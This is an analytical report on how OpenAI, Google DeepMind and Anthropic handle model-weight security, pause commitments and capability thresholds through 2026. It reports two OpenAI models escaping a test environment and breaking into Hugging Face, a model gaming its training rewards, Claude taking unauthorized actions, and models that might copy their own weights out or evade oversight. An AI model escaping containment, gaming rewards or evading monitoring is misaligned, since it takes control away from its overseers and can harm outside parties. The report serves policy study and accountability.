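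### A security standard without an attacker

OpenAI requires 16 security practices for High models. Some are concrete, such as requiring employees to log in with multifactor authentication from managed devices and on-call staff to respond to security incidents around the clock. Others leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. For example, access to a High model "may require additional approvals", while Anthropic's two-party authorization always requires a second person.

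The controls should protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI doesn't say how well the controls should work against any of these attackers, and it doesn't use RAND's levels. It says its practices align with general standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services. These standards are useful evidence that a company runs its security properly, but they don't measure how hard its model weights would be to steal. A company could follow all 16 practices and still be at quite different RAND levels, depending on how thoroughly it carried them out.

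OpenAI is also vaguer about evidence for security than for its other protections. For misuse safeguards, it suggests measurements such as how often expert testers get past them and how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak. For security, it says only that the method is "similar". It promises regular assessments, including third-party audits, with public summaries. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the protections are good enough, but OpenAI has published no threshold for passing.

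This makes OpenAI's promise hard to check. Even an outsider who knew exactly how OpenAI protects its weights would struggle to say whether it met the High standard. When Anthropic narrowed its list of attackers eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, critics could compare the old wording with the new. They couldn't do the same with OpenAI, which has no such list. One benefit of this flexibility is that OpenAI can respond to a new kind of thief without rewriting its rules.

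### If a rival is less careful

The 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if another company develops or releases a model that is High or Critical in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

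Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. OpenAI's last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. It would stop OpenAI from being less careful than its rival, but the least careful developer would still set the minimum standard for everyone else.

OpenAI would find the clause difficult to use for weight security, because developers rarely reveal how well they protect their weights. A rival's open-weight model would be the exception, because published weights plainly have no protection against theft. Almost any protection for OpenAI's own weights would then be "more protective". The only real limit would be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met that condition.

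There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the protections on them. OpenAI does not have to announce when it does this.

### Models rated High

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or hacking, with or without safeguards. By June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and the company outlined extra safeguards and security controls.

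On July 17 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and act on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI rated High for biological risk. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards anyway. It did the same that August for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. This was more cautious than the framework required, because OpenAI had promised only to start work on safeguards if a model looked likely to cross a threshold. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised to apply ASL-3 in cases of doubt.

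OpenAI next turned to cybersecurity, and in December 2025 it was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk in that area, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol, released that summer, had the same rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology, and below High for AI self-improvement.

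OpenAI's public account of weight security hardly changed over this period. In June 2025 it said it relied on access control, infrastructure hardening, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring. The Astra system card lists the same four measures, along with a program to detect insider threats. It also reports that OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. This is an improvement, because a thief who copies an encrypted file also needs the key. But the card does not specify how quickly data can leave, how many people can reach the weights, or which attackers the controls should stop. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report and says that some of its details could help attackers. That is a reasonable justification for omitting technical details, but naming the kind of attacker would reveal little, as Anthropic's policy shows.

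OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in August 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company used the time to strengthen protections against cyber misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. The stricter controls OpenAI introduced that month included better protection of the weights, but it did not give theft as the reason for the delay. OpenAI has not publicly said that it held back the launch of any High-rated model until the weights were secure.

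### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a High rating was about a different safeguard. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against a misaligned model that the framework requires for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the exchange.

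The wording mostly favors the critics. In the cybersecurity row of its table, the OpenAI framework mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the risk, but doesn't make it a condition of the requirement beside it. Elsewhere OpenAI says that a model rated High in any tracked category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, though OpenAI can argue in that report that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. The most natural reading is that the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI could have met it by testing the model's autonomy and documenting the result.

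### Had OpenAI already reached Critical in July 2026?

The question of autonomy came up again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. If either met the Critical definition, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified the necessary protections.

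Several outside experts told Nolan that the definition seemed to fit. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading of it would say yes", since the models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

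Johnson also gave reasons OpenAI might disagree. One way for a model to reach Critical is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. The flaws used in July may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A break-in at one company would also be weak evidence about "many" systems.

But a model needs to meet only one half of the definition, and the other half better supports the critics. It covers a model that devises and carries out a "novel" attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal. It does not mention severity or require many different systems. In explaining the risk, OpenAI gave attacks that use previously unknown flaws as an example of novel operations, and the July models had used such flaws. The critics had a good case, but the public facts did not settle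 whether the models' targets were "hardened", a word OpenAI does not define.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers and the board's safety committee. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, which it described as a response to the incident so that it could strengthen its training systems. It did not say that it was applying the Critical rule.

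On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it did not name the unreleased model. In September, it called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, its first model to reach Critical. This implies that the unreleased model did not reach Critical, but neither the August 7 post nor *Path to Astra* explains why.

OpenAI's decision on Astra also suggests that the company does not read the definition as strictly as possible. According to OpenAI's system card, the security firm Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's own experts had watched the model break into a hardened browser and operating system in the laboratory, and the company rated it Critical.

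## What does Google DeepMind's framework require, and has the company held a model back?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends a level of security for model weights for each dangerous ability the company tests for. The company does not promise to reach that level, and it can keep developing a model with weaker security if it judges that security adequate. There is no public evidence that Google has stopped training a model, or held one back, because its weights could be stolen. In autumn 2026 it kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for 13 days, but did so to prevent misuse by hackers.

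### What happens if the protections are late

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one. When a model passes an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, because the model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, came closer to promising a pause than later versions. The company wrote that if a model reached the warning stage before its protections were ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The aim was to keep any model from reaching a critical level without appropriate security for its weights. The second option let the company continue, for example by running more precise tests to show that the model was still below that level. The company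 had also not yet decided how much security each level needed, so outsiders could not have known when a hold was due.

Google DeepMind (2025) filled that gap in version 2.0, published in February 2025, by recommending a security level for each critical capability. It also softened the response to inadequate protections, saying the plan "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold.

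In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced explicit decisions about whether a model's risk was acceptable in version 3.0 of its framework. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (Google DeepMind, 2026), in force since April 2026, sets out the conditions for those decisions, and its passage on response plans no longer mentions a hold. Adequate weight security is one of the conditions for "further development", so in principle Google should stop training a model that lacks it. Google does not say this explicitly, whereas Anthropic said directly in its May 2025 policy that it would pause.

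The condition also depends on when Google tests. In 2024 the company aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Now it must do a full assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, and it checks earlier versions "as appropriate". A model could therefore reach a critical level during training some time before a full assessment confirmed it.

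### The recommended levels

In 2024 Google DeepMind used its own security scale from 0 to 4. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice. The company equated level 1 with roughly RAND's third level, level 2 with the third to fourth, level 3 with the fourth, and level 4 with the fifth. At level 4, people would generally have no access to the weights, even with a colleague's approval.

In 2025 it dropped this scale and began using RAND's levels directly.

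| What the model can do | 2025 versions | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | SL2 | 2+ |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | 2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations | SL2, added in September | 2+ |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 | 3 |
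| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | 4 |

The descriptions follow the 2026 text, and some of the earlier thresholds were slightly different. No ability calls for SL5.

Google created level 2+, which starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, exercises that imitate advanced hacking groups, and staff who hunt for intruders around the clock. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop much the same attackers, but Google does not claim that 2+ matches SL3. It mentions controls on unilateral access and on copying data out only as possible additions at level 3.

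Anthropic introduced both of those controls for Claude Opus 4 because the model might help with CBRN weapons. For a similar danger, Google recommends only level 2+. Google may well protect its weights better than this, since it says its overall security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, but it has not set itself the same requirement as Anthropic.

Google's main reason is that the amateurs who would benefit most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. Like Anthropic's argument about insiders, this does not cover a more capable thief who puts the weights online, and Google says that a leak could be highly damaging. Google concedes that states might want a model that helps with hacking, but argues that defenders could use AI too, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

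Google considers AI research the more serious case because a thief with enough computing power could use the stolen model to develop stronger ones. Even so, it goes no higher than security level 3 for a model that only speeds up research. It expects most of the speedup to come from several models built into how a company works, so a thief who took only the weights would benefit less.

Google says it follows the goals RAND sets for each security level rather than RAND's list of measures. This is a reasonable use of the scale, because RAND warned against treating the list as a compliance standard. However, it means outsiders cannot check Google's level by going through the list.

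### How a recommendation differs from a commitment

Google DeepMind's recommended security levels are its view of the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". Its own obligation under version 3.1 is looser, because a model at a critical level meets the security condition if its weights have the recommended protection or if Google "otherwise" judges the protection adequate.

The company says it might reach that judgment if, for example, its security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar abilities or risks, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the dangers.

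If a Gemini model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, the recommended level would be 4. But if rivals had similar models at level 3, Google could match that level and continue development. This could realistically happen, since nobody involved in the disputed security reviews of December 2026 put OpenAI or Anthropic at SL4. Google's option to match rivals is also easier to use than OpenAI's clause about careless rivals, which requires OpenAI to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

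*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review on Substack, welcomed level 2+ and concluded that the update improved the framework overall. Its main objection was that Google still relied on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability. It also called the new governance section thin.

The text supports that criticism. In February 2025, Google named three internal bodies that might approve a response plan, including its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. The governance section of version 3.1 is a single paragraph that names none of them. Elsewhere, Google leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function". If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

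Google defends its flexible wording by saying that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so some of its assessments will be subjective. It also wants protections to be proportionate to the danger, "balancing safety with innovation", and expects the best security measures to change. These are good reasons not to write a fixed list of controls into a framework, but they do not explain why Google could not promise to tell the public whenever its security fell below the level it recommends.

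### If other developers do not follow

Google DeepMind says its security recommendations will be effective only if all frontier developers apply them, and will otherwise be "of limited social utility". It has said this in similar words since February 2025. It adds that the field as a whole must take on level 4, the most costly level it recommends.

The argument is strongest when several companies have equally capable models. If one of them protects its weights badly, a thief can steal them from that company. Strong security at the other companies then does little to keep the capability from dangerous people, but it still slows those companies' research.

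The argument for waiting until other developers adopt stronger protections is weaker for a company whose model is ahead of the rest, because a thief cannot get the same ability elsewhere. Even when several companies have equally capable models, a thief may be able to get into only one of them, for example through an employee willing to help. And if every developer waits for the others, none of them will adopt the stronger protections that Google says the whole field needs.

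A company can also publish a safety policy without adopting Google's levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. One of them, OpenAI, does not say which attackers its security should stop. By Google's own reasoning, then, its recommendations may currently do limited good, and it has a justification for not following the most expensive one.

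### Models used inside Google

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, only before general release. That September the company extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reached the framework's critical levels for AI research. Version 3.1 applies it to "high-risk" internal use instead, which could cover a small but dangerous experiment as well as a large rollout.

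For models that reach the levels for CBRN weapons, hacking or manipulation, Google requires misuse safeguards only before outside release. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its employees. Google could therefore let its staff use a model that was very good at hacking before the public filters were ready. The condition on weight security would still apply, because it covers further development as well as release.

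In April 2026 Google also introduced an earlier warning level for models that might undermine human control. A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that danger. The company then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use, and if it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It recommends no particular level of security for the model's weights at this stage.

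Google notes that protecting the weights also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company's systems. Google acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for that danger, but says it uses the scale because nothing better is available.

### What Google reported about each Gemini model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual model card, a short document on a model's limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to governments. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

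That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), said the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google did not withdraw the model, but it responded by testing more often and speeding up work on protections. That August it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, even though this version had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons.

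Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, also passed the alert threshold for hacking without reaching the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported the same result in February 2026 for a model with somewhat better hacking skills. The policy-tracking site ConductAtlas quotes Google's response as "we continue to deploy mitigations in this domain", which does not distinguish between filters for users and protection of the weights.

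None of these results required Google to show that it had reached a recommended security level, because reaching an alert threshold only calls for a closer look and a response plan. If Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro had reached the critical level for hacking, the framework would have recommended SL2.

Google published a much longer report when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. This was the most important result for weight security. The critical level that calls for level 3 security requires a substantial acceleration of AI progress, so by this finding Argon had not reached it. No result on hacking, CBRN weapons or manipulation could have raised the recommended security level above 2+, because Google has set no higher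 thresholds for those dangers.

The same report's chapter on safety and security protections has headings for training, safeguards while the model is in use, account monitoring, control of the AI itself, and access for trusted users. None is about protecting the weights from theft.

### Was Gemini 4 delayed for security?

Google announced Argon on September 30, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, the company limited access to vetted cybersecurity experts to keep hackers from misusing the model. It also voluntarily gave the US government early access and planned to gather testers' feedback before a wider release.

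The experts got access through the Fairwind Program. The headline of *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) indicates that they could use the model without its usual restrictions. Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The public version was supposed to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks. On October 13, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

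This was a voluntary restricted release to prevent misuse, and it lasted 13 days. It gave defenders a short head start in fixing flaws but did little to prevent theft.

The longer wait came before Argon was announced. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no new Pro or flagship Gemini model between Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19 and Argon on October 13, a gap of nearly eight months. The previous gap, from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, was three months. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), said Argon came after "months of delays" and a leadership shake-up at Google DeepMind.

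Google kept releasing smaller models in the meantime, with four new versions of Gemini Flash between May and September. These releases give little indication of why the larger model was delayed. Technical trouble, the change of leadership or unfinished protections could each have contributed.

A news search for delayed Google releases found no report that attributed those months of delay to weight security or containment. The search was narrow and did not look separately for pauses in training or testing, which Google could have made without announcing them. Security may therefore still have caused a delay.

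## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause in February 2026?

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause training when a model needed stronger weight security than the company had. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. This argument is weaker for theft than for other dangers, because stolen weights can give a careless developer the careful one's lead. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but neither applies when several rivals have similar models and inadequate security, which was roughly the situation at the end of 2026.

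### What happened to the security standards

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to meet a security standard for each dangerous ability. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry recommendations but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The table compares the parts about weight security. The thresholds in the two versions match only roughly.

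| What the model can do | Required of Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan, February 2026 | Recommended for the industry, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 security | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | ASL-4 security expected, details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly RAND SL4 |
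| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, to stop theft by states | Research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers; AI-checked logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest level of access |

Anthropic now uses the term "ASL" only for protections it already has, because it found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. ASL-3 therefore remains as a minimum, but Anthropic dropped ASL-4 before writing it. Its target for defense against attacks by states became a recommendation to the industry. Its own plan includes research on the problem but sets no level of security to reach.

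Anthropic also lowered the level of security it considers necessary for the least advanced of these dangers. In 2025 it said that a model able to help amateurs build weapons needed protection against organized criminals and corporate spies. The new recommendation refers to "opportunistic" attackers, whom Anthropic expected its older, weaker ASL-2 standard to stop. A developer that followed it would still have to argue convincingly that small groups could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, but it might need less security than Anthropic already had.

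### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. In February Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development and release until it can make that case or loses its lead. Those recommendations include roughly SL4 security, so a company far ahead of its rivals might have to wait until its weights are better protected.

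Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model has contained the risk. It must then match their protections. If a single rival adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

A race among several companies, at least one of which has weak security, falls between these two cases. Anthropic has no duty to delay in such a race. If all the companies are vulnerable to the same foreign intelligence service, each one's weak security helps excuse the others from delaying.

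The old policy already had an exception for careless rivals, so the rewrite mainly changed what happens when evidence about rivals is missing. Until February, Anthropic had to point to a careless rival before it could lower its own requirements. Now it has to stop only if it has clear evidence that it has no close rival, or strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. Developers reveal little about unreleased models or security, so that evidence will often be missing, which now counts against a pause instead of in favor of one.

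Some of Anthropic's duties apply regardless of what its competitors do. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether its models have crossed a threshold, whether its protections match its recommendations, and why it is going ahead. If its reasoning relies heavily on the risks that rivals create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

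### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic presents the problem as one of collective action. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, not on one company's models.
2. If one developer pauses to improve its protections, others may keep training and releasing models with weaker ones.
3. The developer that paused falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence how others behave.
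4. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
5. A pause by one careful company could therefore make the world less safe.

Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

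The first premise is sound. The second is plausible, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reserve the option to relax their protections if others do. The third depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stops for three weeks to finish a security control will probably still be at the frontier, but one that waits until it can protect against the best intelligence services might not. The old promise had no time limit, so Anthropic could not know how long a pause it was agreeing to.

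The argument also assumes that a pause would not persuade anyone else to stop. Anthropic had once hoped that it would. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic explains that it had expected the thresholds to be moments when it could show governments and other companies the evidence and urge them to act too.

Anthropic gave three reasons why its promise to pause had not worked. First, tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to build the protections for the most advanced models.

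For that last point, Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was not currently possible. This supports not promising SL5, but Anthropic recommends SL4, one level lower, and did not explain why it could not commit to that.

### Does the argument work for stolen weights?

If a developer never trains a model, thieves have one fewer to steal, even if its rivals keep training theirs. How much this reduces the risk depends on which other models the thieves can steal. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a spy agency has an independent 20% chance of stealing each one. The agency then has a 49% chance of stealing at least one. If one company does not train its model, that chance falls to 36%, about a quarter lower. If the agency has a 70% chance against each company, the pause only lowers its chance of stealing at least one from 97% to 91%.

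These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate the benefit of a pause, because an agency that can steal from one company may well be able to steal from them all. If Anthropic's rivals have equally capable models and poor security, Anthropic can reasonably argue that pausing alone does little to prevent theft.

If Anthropic's model is clearly better than the others, a pause protects much more and the case for continuing is weaker. Anthropic wants careful developers to stay ahead, but a lead only helps if they can prevent their models from being stolen. If a careful company races ahead with weak security, the careless competitor it was trying to beat could end up with its model.

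Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead partly reflects this. But a model can be worth stealing even if it is not far ahead of every competitor. In a close race, a government whose own companies are a year behind would still gain from stealing any of the leading models, and Anthropic's promise to delay would not apply.

### Criticism of the change

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of giving up firm barriers to releasing models and relying instead on arguments that seem reasonable to the company. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that openly breaking a commitment was better than silently breaking it later, and "especially better than silently changing the RSP right before a release". Anthropic had done something close to that in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4.

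In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organization GovAI likewise preferred honesty to promises Anthropic would not keep. GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new system still depends on Anthropic reporting on itself.

A harsher objection is that the promise never constrained Anthropic, because the company withdrew it before it became hard to keep. The timing fits, since Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. The objection is too strong for ASL-3, because the company built expensive protections that it says the policy pushed it to build. It is much more convincing for ASL-4, because Anthropic promised security against states for models that did not yet exist, never defined that security, and withdrew the promise as such models came closer.

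Anthropic replies that it could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. This is a good defense of its honesty, but it doesn't explain why the company replaced the duty to pause with so little. It could, for example, have promised a pause of limited length, or a public explanation each time it trained a model without the recommended security.

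Some evidence suggests that goals without penalties can work. Anthropic planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that would outperform the hundreds of outsiders in its reward program at finding jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. But that goal was about misuse safeguards and didn't require Anthropic to hold back a model, so it is a weak test of what the company would do under commercial pressure.

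### Four revisions and a threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, was still current in early December. None of the revisions restored the duty to pause, and the recommendation of roughly SL4 security stayed the same.

Anthropic first revised the new text on April 2 because readers had found it unclear. The company said it had always been free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It now says in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment requires it. This is a statement of intent, and an outsider could not show that the company had broken it.

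Other revisions mean that a model must now be more capable before the SL4 recommendation applies. Under the February wording, a model met the threshold for new biological or chemical weapons if it could significantly help a team backed by experts. Since May, it must be able to stand in for specialists so rare that there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind.

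The threshold for AI research proved even harder to define. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it sees, or expects to see, the pace of AI progress double, with automated research the probable cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If methods and computing power together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold at double speed. In July the company ruled that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady.

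On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based that decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was not certain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

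Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security at a similar threshold, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic had also promised to describe the necessary protections before training any model that reached that threshold. If that policy had still been in force, the company would have needed protection against theft by states, a temporary substitute, or its exception for careless rivals to continue. The withdrawn promise might therefore have begun to matter within nine months.

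### What the Risk Reports say about weight security

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with the new policy in February 2026 and another in August. In August it acknowledged gaps in its security against sophisticated insiders and against states using novel chains of attacks. By its own account, then, Anthropic had not reached the security it recommends for models that dramatically speed up AI research.

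Anthropic also discusses weight security in an appendix on monitoring the models its staff use, alongside sandboxes and other measures for blocking harmful actions. That section is less than a page long. Its placement suggests that Anthropic is concerned there partly about a model copying its own weights, not only about theft by humans.

The contractors who misused a key to Claude Mythos Preview that spring took no weights, but Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, after the route they used had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web. Using a model without permission is much easier than copying its weights, so the incident is weak evidence about how well the weights are protected. It is still a reason not to assume that Anthropic would quickly notice every intruder.

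The information also ages quickly. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report describes the company as of July 15. When Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, its latest public account of weight security was almost four months out of date.

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February, it discloses such a security shortfall instead of pausing. The policy has made the company more open about the gap between its security and its recommendations, and outsiders can use that information to press for improvement. However, the policy sets no deadline for closing the gap.

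### Slowing down without stopping

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier seen no immediate need to pause if its safeguards were followed, but by autumn was arguing for slower progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

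In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed stopping or pausing AI development. He called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits were great, and he believed developers could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wanted laws to set the pace for everyone, which fits the argument Anthropic made in February.

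But Anthropic also took two steps alone. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei had proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's rise is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to ruin the company.

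Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days were so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thought the only safe choice was to stop. The waiting period does not protect the finished weights from theft. Delaying pretraining helps for a while, but Anthropic presented the delay as a way to slow AI progress, not to secure its weights.

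## What did Anthropic hold back or slow down around Claude Mythos in spring 2026?

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, the same day the company published the policy that dropped its promise to pause. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected organizations because it feared that hackers would misuse it. In early April it also began moving engineers and researchers to security work, partly because it thought well-resourced attackers might want Mythos. This reassignment is the closest known case of a developer slowing down to protect its weights, but Anthropic did not announce a halt to training.

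Between February and June the company held back or interrupted five different things.

| When | What Anthropic did | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded part of Mythos Preview's RL training | Three days of training | The model had learned to game its rewards |
| February | Kept an early version from widespread use by staff | 24 hours | To check that it would not damage company systems |
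| April 7 | Kept Mythos Preview from the public | Nine weeks, until a similar model launched with new filters | Misuse by hackers |
| Early April | Moved staff to security work and stopped most new product features | Until early summer for most teams | Defenses were falling behind, including those against theft |
| April | Froze changes to its RL tasks | About a month | Faulty training tasks |

### The restricted release

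Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore held back widespread internal use for 24 hours, which it had never done before. During that time, staff checked how the model behaved to make sure it would not damage internal systems.

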